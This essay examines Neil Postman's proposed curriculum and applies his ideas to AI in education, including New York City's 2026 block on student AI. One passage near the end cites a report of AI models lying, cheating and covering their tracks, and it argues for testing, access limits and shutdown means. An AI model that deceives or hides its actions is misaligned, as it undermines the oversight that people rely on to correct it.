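*A most mischievous word*, an article in Harvard's *Misinformation Review*, describes a lesson from the 1970s in which Postman compared two pieces of propaganda. One was a letter to an Indianapolis newspaper in the voice of a soldier killed in Vietnam. The other was an apparently factual paragraph that made George Jackson, a prison revolutionary with a violent record, sound almost like a choirboy. Postman thought the letter was less worrying because anyone could see that its author was trying to stir up patriotic feeling.

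Postman had been less confident that semantics was enough in his 1969 speech to the National Council of Teachers of English, *Bullshit and the Art of Crap-Detection* (Postman, 1969). Borrowing the term "crap detector" from Ernest Hemingway, he said that schools could do nothing better for children than help them recognize fake communication. But he denied that this was mainly a matter of technique. He said that Vice President Spiro Agnew or his writers knew as much semantics as anyone in the room, and that semantics had not kept Hayakawa from becoming one of Ronald Reagan's best friends. Each person's crap-detector "is embedded in his value system", he argued, and he admitted that he knew very little about how to teach the skill. The political jibes are unfair, since a person can understand language and vote Republican, but he was right about technique, because someone who has learned how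 slogans work can also write better ones. In 1992 Postman makes much larger claims for semantics. He may expect the ascent of humanity to supply the values, but he doesn't say so.

### The "ample evidence"

On page 195 Postman writes that there is "certainly ample evidence" that semantics improves students' reading and writing, but he cites none. Levinson likewise refers to "numerous studies" showing better composition, among other benefits. Two controlled studies by people within the movement did find benefits, but these were in students' attitudes.

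In *A Language Approach to Prejudice* (1972), Black reported an experiment with 277 eleventh-year students at a high school in the Bronx. Black had taken Postman's language courses, and a general semantics foundation helped pay for the research. He matched three groups for age, sex, intelligence and ethnic background. For six weeks, 113 students studied general semantics, 83 had lessons against prejudice, and 81 had ordinary English. Four teachers each taught one class of every kind, so that differences in teaching skill would not favor one method. Average scores for ethnocentrism, authoritarianism and social distance (how close people are willing to get to members of other groups) fell in the semantics group and rose in the other two. The students who had lessons against prejudice mostly did worst.

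That is a striking result, but Black's article does not give the size of the changes. Students who had just spent six weeks learning to distrust generalizations about groups would have known which answers on an ethnocentrism questionnaire looked foolish, so their answers may have changed for that reason and not because they had become less prejudiced.

Levinson, in *A General Semantics Approach to Reducing Student Alienation*, describes a randomized study of 70 eighth and ninth graders with signs of alienation. Half had sixteen weekly lessons in general semantics and half had conventional guidance lessons. The semantics groups improved more on measures of powerlessness, self-estrangement and rejection of the school's goals, with differences that would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. A colleague sat in to check that the counselor treated both sets of students fairly. Here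 too, the lessons were close to what the test measured, so a student who learns ways of coping with problems may be quicker to deny feeling powerless, whether or not his or her essays improve.

Livingston's 1965 study of general semantics and critical reading is the closest to Postman's claim. Follman and Hernandez, in *An Investigation of the Effects of Four Critical Thinking Procedures*, cite it as evidence that middle-class pupils can improve. Their own experiment, in twelve Florida schools, tried other methods, including the analysis of propaganda and a programmed logic text. After about three weeks, ninth graders had gained on four of the five parts of a critical-thinking test but not significantly on the total score. One study of critical reading and some encouraging results about attitudes are not ample evidence about reading and writing.

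Postman makes his claim harder to check by predicting that students of semantics will find reading tests difficult, because they will keep asking whether the passage is true. By his own standard of falsifiability, he should have said what result would count against him. A fair trial is easy enough to design, since teachers could grade essays by students who had and hadn't taken the course without knowing which were which.

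General semantics has also lost standing as a theory. The linguist Alwin Fill writes in *The Language Impact* that many scholars no longer regard it as a serious school. That matters less in the classroom, because a student can learn to tell a report from a judgment without taking any view of Korzybski.

### Art, technology and religion

In the humanities, Postman wants schools to stay "as far from contemporary works as possible". Students get popular music and television everywhere else, while their ignorance of older art is "cavernous". He admits that many will find Shakespeare or Haydn tedious, even painful, and that this will be painful for their teachers too. His argument from scarcity is weaker now, since a student can call up a Haydn symphony as easily as the latest hit. His better argument is that older art demands a kind of attention people don't acquire by themselves, which would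 justify a teacher even when the recording is free.

Postman does not promise that the classics will make anyone good. In 1969 he called that belief the most amusing of his profession's superstitions and pointed out that Joseph Goebbels had a doctorate in Romantic drama.

The writers, composers and painters whom Postman names are all European or American men. This is an odd list for a story about humanity, particularly since Postman reports in chapter ten the complaint that Bloom's story of Western civilization leaves most people out. The theme doesn't require the omission. A mathematics teacher who follows Postman's advice about history will soon come to Indian numerals and Arabic algebra, and a "histories teacher" would have to ask who compiled the list and why. But a school that used only his examples would teach something close to Bloom's program under a broader name.

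Postman ends with two subjects he calls indispensable. The first, the history of technology, would show students how inventions change social and mental life. He suggests connecting eyeglasses, invented in the thirteenth century, with gene-splicing, since in both cases people refused to accept the bodies they were born with. Of all the courses, this one bears most directly on critical distance. The second is comparative religion, in which a class would read parts of Genesis, the New Testament, the Koran and the Bhagavad-Gita as attempts to answer questions about the meaning of existence. Postman adds the *Communist Manifesto* because millions of people had been devoted to it. He worries about the belief that schools must avoid religion entirely, but the law did not require this. In *Abington School District v. Schempp* (1963), the Supreme Court struck down devotional Bible reading in public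 schools but said that they could study religion objectively.

### Earlier and later versions

Postman had changed his mind about what schools should resist. In *Teaching as a Subversive Activity* (1969), he and Charles Weingartner wanted students' questions to drive the lessons and expected teachers to keep their opinions mostly to themselves. Ten years later, in *Teaching as a Conserving Activity*, he gave schools a more conservative task. *Vanessa Domine on Neil Postman* (2016), a memoir by one of his doctoral students, describes this task as counterbalancing the social disconnection and empty messages that children met outside school. A note in *Technopoly* refers readers to the 1979 book for a somewhat fuller version of the curriculum. By 1992 Postman was recommending an education that was expressly "not child-centered", though he still wanted students to recognize nonsense.

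He continued to revise his curriculum in *The End of Education* (1995), which offers five narratives that might give schools a purpose. In "Spaceship Earth", people are stewards of the planet. "The Fallen Angel" presents knowledge as a series of errors and corrections, and "The American Experiment" presents the country as a continuing argument. "The Laws of Diversity" treats difference as a source of vitality and excellence, while "The Word Weavers/The World Makers" is about how people make their world through language. Much of the 1992 curriculum survives in these narratives, but the fallen angel is a more cautious theme than the ascent of humanity and fits better with a suspicion of progress. The American narrative also includes the country's story without requiring loyalty to its government.

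In *Rethinking educational innovations*, McCullough (2025) applies the idea of the loving resistance fighter to the classroom. He argues that schools, influenced by Silicon Valley, rush to adopt new technologies and overlook their drawbacks. He wants teachers to recover older innovations, above all print and typography, because they encourage rational deliberation, and to use them alongside digital tools. This policy is gentler than excluding contemporary works and probably easier to carry out. Because his argument is about print in general, a school would still have to find out whether its own students deliberate better with a book.

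Domine's experience suggests that the teacher matters as much as the medium. While studying with Postman, she helped New York City schools use computers, and argued with him about it. She saw students collaborate and make discoveries when teachers planned carefully, but teachers with a weak grasp of their subject got little from the machines. She conceded to Postman that the successes were too few to justify the expense.

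### What the program could achieve

His own program would require even more of teachers. Postman admits that there were few suitable textbooks, that nobody had prepared teachers to understand their subjects historically, and that educators would have to learn how to teach this way to children of different ages. Black's experiment suggests that semantics is manageable, since four ordinary English teachers taught the course and all recommended it. A physics teacher who must also become a historian of physics would have more to learn. Postman also says that the existing subjects can stay, but he adds courses in semantics, comparative religion, the philosophy of science, and the history of technology without saying what a school should drop to fit them into the timetable.

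Postman writes that he has "no illusion" that such an education program can halt the advance of technological thinking (p. 199). He says it may help to start and sustain a serious conversation that lets people gain some distance from that way of thinking, and then criticize and modify it.

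## The remedy in arguments about AI and human agency

The conversation about technology that Postman hoped for is now mostly about artificial intelligence, which he discussed in chapter seven of *Technopoly*, "The Ideology of Machines". He claims there that people use computers to escape responsibility and that no machine will ever understand anything. The two claims are easy to confuse, but his remedy depends far more on the one about responsibility.

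### "The computer calculates"

Postman's first example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s. It turned a user's statements into questions, much as a therapist might, and some users refused to believe they were talking to a machine. Postman gets some details wrong. He thinks ELIZA showed how easy it was to pass Alan Turing's test, but Turing imagined a questioner who was trying to expose the machine. He also calls the program a "Turing machine", which is an abstract model of computation.

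In an essay excerpted in (Roughly) Daily's *The clearest way to see through a culture* (2026), the journalist Matt Pearce retells the story of Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him build ELIZA for months. After a few exchanges with the program, she asked him to leave the room so that she could have some privacy. This is a problem for Postman's idea of critical distance, because she knew that a person had made ELIZA and it still didn't feel strange to her. A course in the history of technology might have no more effect than that knowledge did.

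Postman thinks the computer spreads the idea that humans are machines for processing information. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", said that even his thermostat had beliefs, namely that the room was too hot, too cold or just right. Postman objects that McCarthy redefined belief as behavior. He finds the same confusion in newspaper reports from November 1988, when a self-copying program clogged some six thousand computers and reporters wrote of infection, quarantine and vaccines.

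This way of talking worries Postman because people who say a computer falls ill will also say it makes decisions. "We use the computer to calculate" becomes "The computer calculates", and when a teller explains that the computers are down, nobody at the bank seems responsible. Postman calls this an "agentic shift", the psychologist Stanley Milgram's term for handing responsibility to a more abstract agent. In Milgram's experiments, volunteers gave what they believed were painful electric shocks because a man in charge told them to. Postman applies the idea to people who defer to a machine. He admits that as a university administrator he occasionally told people what "the computer" had determined, and that nobody ever replied, "Garbage in, garbage out."

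Postman goes too far when he suggests that Adolf Eichmann might have escaped trial if he had been able to blame a battery of computers. The court in Jerusalem did not excuse Eichmann for following orders, and it would hardly have excused him for following a computer's instructions. The ordinary cases are more convincing because nobody in them is looking for someone to blame.

Postman also makes the mistake he describes. On page 111 he writes that the computer "claims sovereignty over the whole range of human experience", and on page 119 that it "argues" for technical solutions. Horning complains that critics of this kind turn technology into "an autonomous historical agent", and these sentences support his complaint. A reader who pictures the computer claiming and arguing will think less about the firms that sell it and the managers who buy it. Postman is better on bureaucrats, who he says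 welcome a machine that makes their decisions look like someone else's.

### Whether machines understand

Postman's other claim is that artificial intelligence "does not and cannot" lead to a creature that understands and feels. He takes meaning to be more than the combination of symbols. It includes feelings and sensations that people sometimes can't put into symbols, and he holds that human mental life is rooted in biology. He calls this a plain fact and offers little argument for it, so he won't persuade a reader who suspects that silicon could support the same kind of mental life. Others still make similar claims. *Offloading Ourselves*, in The New Atlantis, holds that chatbots mimic empathy but cannot enter into another person's inner life.

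The remedy doesn't depend on this claim. Suppose a hospital buys a program that really understands medicine, and understands it better than its doctors do. The hospital still chose the program and decided when a doctor may overrule it, so it must answer to the patient, as it would for a brilliant surgeon on its staff. The surgeon would share the blame, and perhaps a machine with real understanding could too, but the hospital would still be responsible. If anything, the agentic shift becomes more tempting as machines improve, because it takes confidence to overrule a system that is usually right.

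One of the resistance fighter's ten traits, the refusal to mistake calculation for judgment, does need revision. It is easy advice when the calculations are crude. But if a program's conclusions are more accurate than most people's, there must be a reason other than accuracy to leave a decision to a person. One reason might be that we can question a person and hold them to their reasons. Another might be that people may lose skills they don't use. Postman reports this second worry on page 121, where a scientist at the Federal Aviation Administration wonders whether automated flight leaves pilots unable to respond creatively when something goes wrong.

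### Postman's readers on AI

Several writers have applied Postman directly to AI. In *Neil Postman on AI and education*, Fallon (2025) wrote the speech he imagines Postman giving today. His Postman calls AI a "metaphor-defining machine" that reshapes writing and thinking but cannot cultivate judgment, values or moral understanding, and tells students to prefer wisdom to accuracy or output. The speech is a fair imitation of chapter seven, including that chapter's weaker claim, but Fallon invented it, so it is evidence of his views rather than Postman's.

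In *The (Neil) Postman Always Rings Twice*, Mishra and Heath (2024) apply the five ideas of Postman's 1998 talk to generative AI in schools. One idea is that every technology involves a trade-off. With AI, they suggest, students may give up the struggle between confusion and understanding, in which much learning happens, though they say they don't know what that loss would amount to. They also quote a writer who predicted in 1933 that the talking picture might matter as much to education as the wheel had to transportation. Films changed lessons very little, but they changed the world outside, and schools responded by teaching students to watch critically. By this reasoning, a school that keeps AI out of its classrooms still has to teach about it.

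*Intention Is All You Need* (2024) draws on Postman's book about television. Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, expected automation to bring back the variety of handicraft, citing a machine that could make eighty kinds of tailpipe in succession. The paper prefers Postman's account of the electric age and concludes that the "message" of AI is convergence.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, is more hopeful. In *It's Time to Dismantle the Technopoly*, published in The New Yorker in December 2023, he observes that AI companies describe their advances as inevitable, just as Postman would have predicted, but that some people have declined to adapt. His main example is the Writers Guild of America, whose new contract limited studios' use of AI in screenwriting. Newport calls this attitude "techno-selectionism", meaning that people can welcome experiments and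 still reject inventions that do more harm than good. In *Standing Up to Technology*, published on his own site, he adds that the age of technopoly seems to be ending.

Newport wants this selection to happen at every scale, from personal decisions to regulation, so he gives politics a larger role than Postman did. He also concedes that widespread vaccine hesitancy is an example of techno-selectionism, which weakens his case. Postman's information filters had the same problem. Newport's test is whether a technology does net harm, so a parent who refuses a vaccine can at least be shown to be mistaken. But the test also requires weighing benefits against harms, which Postman distrusted when the harms were to things like friendship or memory.

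Writing in The New Atlantis, Alan Jacobs begins, "Neil Postman was right. So what?" He says that the whole tradition of criticism to which Postman belonged has failed even to slow the advance of technopoly. The screenwriters' contract is some evidence against this, but the writers won it by striking together, which is not among Postman's ten traits.

### The freedom to refuse

Brad East (2026) argues more plainly for individual refusal in *You Don't Have to Use AI*. He writes that people ask how they should use AI when they should first ask whether they are free not to, and he answers that they are. He borrows a point from C. S. Lewis, who noticed that communists urged him to help the revolution because it was bound to come, even though a revolution that was bound to come wouldn't need his help.

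East is arguing against the political scientist Yascha Mounk, who had mocked the writer Jia Tolentino for criticizing AI without having used ChatGPT. Mounk compared her to a nineteenth-century priest who denounces the railways and boasts of never having ridden on one. East replies that nobody has to drive a car to see the exhaust, and that the more disruptive a technology is, the more slowly people should adopt it.

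East is right that even if AI is inevitable, that is no reason to join in. His reply about exhaust works for harms that anyone can see from outside, but less well for judgments of what AI can do, where someone who last looked two years ago will probably be wrong. People are also not equally free to refuse. An essayist can easily decline to use a chatbot, while a clerk whose employer requires one may have to find another job. L. M. Sacasas also writes in The Convivial Society's *Your AI Is Not a Tool* that AI is "an environment, and you are in it". A person can put down a tool, but someone who declines to use AI still encounters it in email and hiring.

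Some critics of AI rule out refusing to use it. *The Mechanical Yes-Man* (2025), a paper on university teaching, grants that AI can create an illusion of progress while students avoid the difficulties that would educate them. But it says that whether universities should use AI "is not ours to settle", and calls attempts to police it "impractical and futile". That may be true of adults who write essays on their own laptops, but it is less plausible for a primary school, which chooses the software its pupils use.

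### New York City's rule

On September 2, 2026, New York City, which has the largest school system in the United States, decided to keep generative AI away from students from preschool through eighth grade for one school year (NYC Mayor's Office, *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First*, 2026). The rule covers nearly 600,000 children, about two-thirds of enrollment, with exceptions for assistive technology and for students learning English. Up to 50,000 high school students may try one of five approved tools, and all high school students take two 45-minute lessons on AI and its risks. Mayor Zohran Mamdani said that the tech industry wanted people to believe AI in early education was "not only inevitable, but necessary", and that his administration disagreed. Los Angeles announced its own moratorium the same week (Klein, *New York, Los Angeles Restrict Student AI Use*, 2026).

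Postman's questions apply to AI in classrooms, starting with what problem it would solve. In *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, Samuels defends the high school trials on the grounds that a teacher working with one small group can't help the other students, and a worksheet can't respond to them. That is a real problem for both students and teachers, though a second adult in the room would also solve it, at a higher cost. Samuels also mentions a new problem, which is that AI makes it easier for students to skip thinking they need to do themselves.

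The question about harm applies to the block as well as to the software. The city doesn't control what children use at home, so a child with a paid subscription and an attentive parent may still have a good AI tutor while a classmate has none.

The question about language also applies to "career readiness", the purpose of another of the city's exceptions. In *Old Texts, New Tech*, Czaia (2026) contrasts the pressure to prepare children for a changing workplace with Postman's remark that learning to make a life is quite different from learning to make a living. Julie Samuels, who heads the technology industry group Tech:NYC, welcomed the career tools and asked the city to extend access beyond an hour a week. She also sits on the task force that will help decide what comes next. Postman wanted people to ask whose interests a technology's promoters represent, and Samuels represents the industry's.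 Parents, teachers and union representatives will also have seats on the task force.

New York City may not learn much from its year-long block because it applied the block to every school at once, leaving no similar group of children in the city for comparison. It would have learned more by starting with half the schools. The coalition of advisers must also report in April 2027, before the school year ends.

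This rule is collective. It applies even to a seven-year-old who has never thought about technology, and it binds parents who would have preferred the software. Mamdani does not use AI himself, as Gioino (2026) reported in Fortune, but that is individual resistance of the kind Postman describes and affects only his own habits. Newport quotes a former Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, on why parents may want a collective rule: keeping children off social media is much more effective when families agree to do it together. A child who abstains alone loses touch with friends who don't.

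### Practice scores and exam scores

The best-known experiment on AI and learning, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), supports part of the city's policy. It involved nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In math practice sessions, some students used an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version that teachers had helped design to give hints instead of answers, and others had only their books and notes. All the students then took an exam without help.

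During practice, students with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and students with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. On the exam, the chatbot group did 17 percent worse than the group without AI, while the tutor group did about the same as that group. The tutor's safeguards therefore prevented the harm, but its users' higher practice scores brought no visible gain in learning.

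This is a good example of what Postman feared from efficiency, since a school that looked only at the practice scores would have bought the more harmful product. It is weaker support for the block itself, because the students in Turkey were of high school age, when New York allows limited use, and the result is little evidence about seven-year-olds. It is more relevant to the high school trials, where the city should test students without the software before deciding that the software works. GPT-4 is also an old model. Newer models make fewer mistakes, so they are less likely to mislead students that way, but more reliable answers are also more tempting to copy.

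A 2025 experiment at MIT's Media Lab gets more attention than it deserves as evidence about learning. Sources and Methods (2026) recounts how the team had people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools, and recorded their brain activity. The ChatGPT users finished faster and showed weaker activity, but that would be expected of people who did less of the work. An exam taken without help, as in Turkey, is the better test of learning.

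### Systems that other people run

The rule protects a child in New York whether or not she has any critical distance, but an adult with plenty of it may have no protection. Suppose a lender's software rejects his loan application. Postman compares people in this position to Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*, who never learns what he is accused of. The applicant may know exactly what to ask, including who entered the data and on what assumptions, but he can't make the lender answer.

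Postman's ten traits strengthen a person's own capacity to judge. Many people who call for human agency in the face of AI mean society's capacity to direct AI systems and to stop them. A person can have excellent judgment even if society has very little control over AI. Horning makes the political part of this point when he says that people must set the limits on technology collectively.

New York's policy includes a small piece of the second kind. Samuels forbids schools to use AI for grading, for monitoring behavior, or for decisions about placement, promotion and graduation, and he holds teachers responsible for whatever they produce with its help. This in effect prohibits the agentic shift, because a principal who holds a student back can't tell the parents that the computer determined it.

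Such rules are harder to write for systems that act with little supervision. Newer AI agents can operate other software and even robots. Jo Anne Simon, a state assemblymember who supported the block, cited a report of AI models lying, cheating and covering their tracks. When a system does something nobody ordered, the answer to Postman's question about who is responsible is still usually the company that built it or the one that deployed it. But assigning blame afterward doesn't control the system. People also have to test it beforehand, restrict what it can reach, and keep a working means of shutting it off. Suspicion may lead a citizen to demand these safeguards, but it isn't enough to put them in place.

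The resistance fighter can still examine the purposes of AI, which specialists in control may neglect. When members of Congress pressed OpenAI's Sam Altman about the dangers of AI in 2023, he proposed a federal agency to enforce safety standards. Newport complains that this shifted the conversation from why OpenAI was developing the technology to how. The complaint is a little unfair, since a safety agency would be useful whatever OpenAI's reasons. But a society could control its AI systems very well and still use them for purposes that nobody had examined.

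### Discovery with machines

AI also creates a problem for Postman's curriculum, whose theme is the ascent of humanity. In 1992 he could write that there were no "great computerers" as there were great writers and painters. He also cited the astronomer Bernard Lovell's fear that computers were stifling the lucky accidents that science depends on.

In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that, with the help of AI, he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Generations of mathematicians had failed to prove it. Any history of mathematics that follows Postman's plan will have to include the proof, which doesn't fit easily into a story of human ascent.

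If a machine produced the decisive step in the proof, a teacher who credits only the people involved has taught the history wrongly, because students should learn from a history of discovery where the ideas came from. The teacher could still count the proof as a human achievement, since people built the machine and chose the problem. Postman's objection to "The computer calculates" seems to favor this view, because someone who won't let a computer take the blame should hesitate to give it the credit. But people can be responsible for a machine's work without having come up with its ideas. A bank is responsible for its software whether or not anyone there could have done the sums.

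The theme can survive if it is more about understanding than about who discovered something first. Postman wanted an educated person to be able to follow the argument, and a proof that no one can follow teaches people little, whether a person or a machine found it. Sloan (2026), in *The human voice*, admires Alpöge's note for a similar reason. He finds it "clearly and beautifully human", unlike the smooth, unsigned publications of the big AI companies, which make him ask who wrote them. Students could study the note alongside the failed attempts that came before it. They would also want to know why they should spend years learning to prove things that a machine can prove faster. Postman expected students to find Haydn tedious, but he did not have to answer that question about mathematics.
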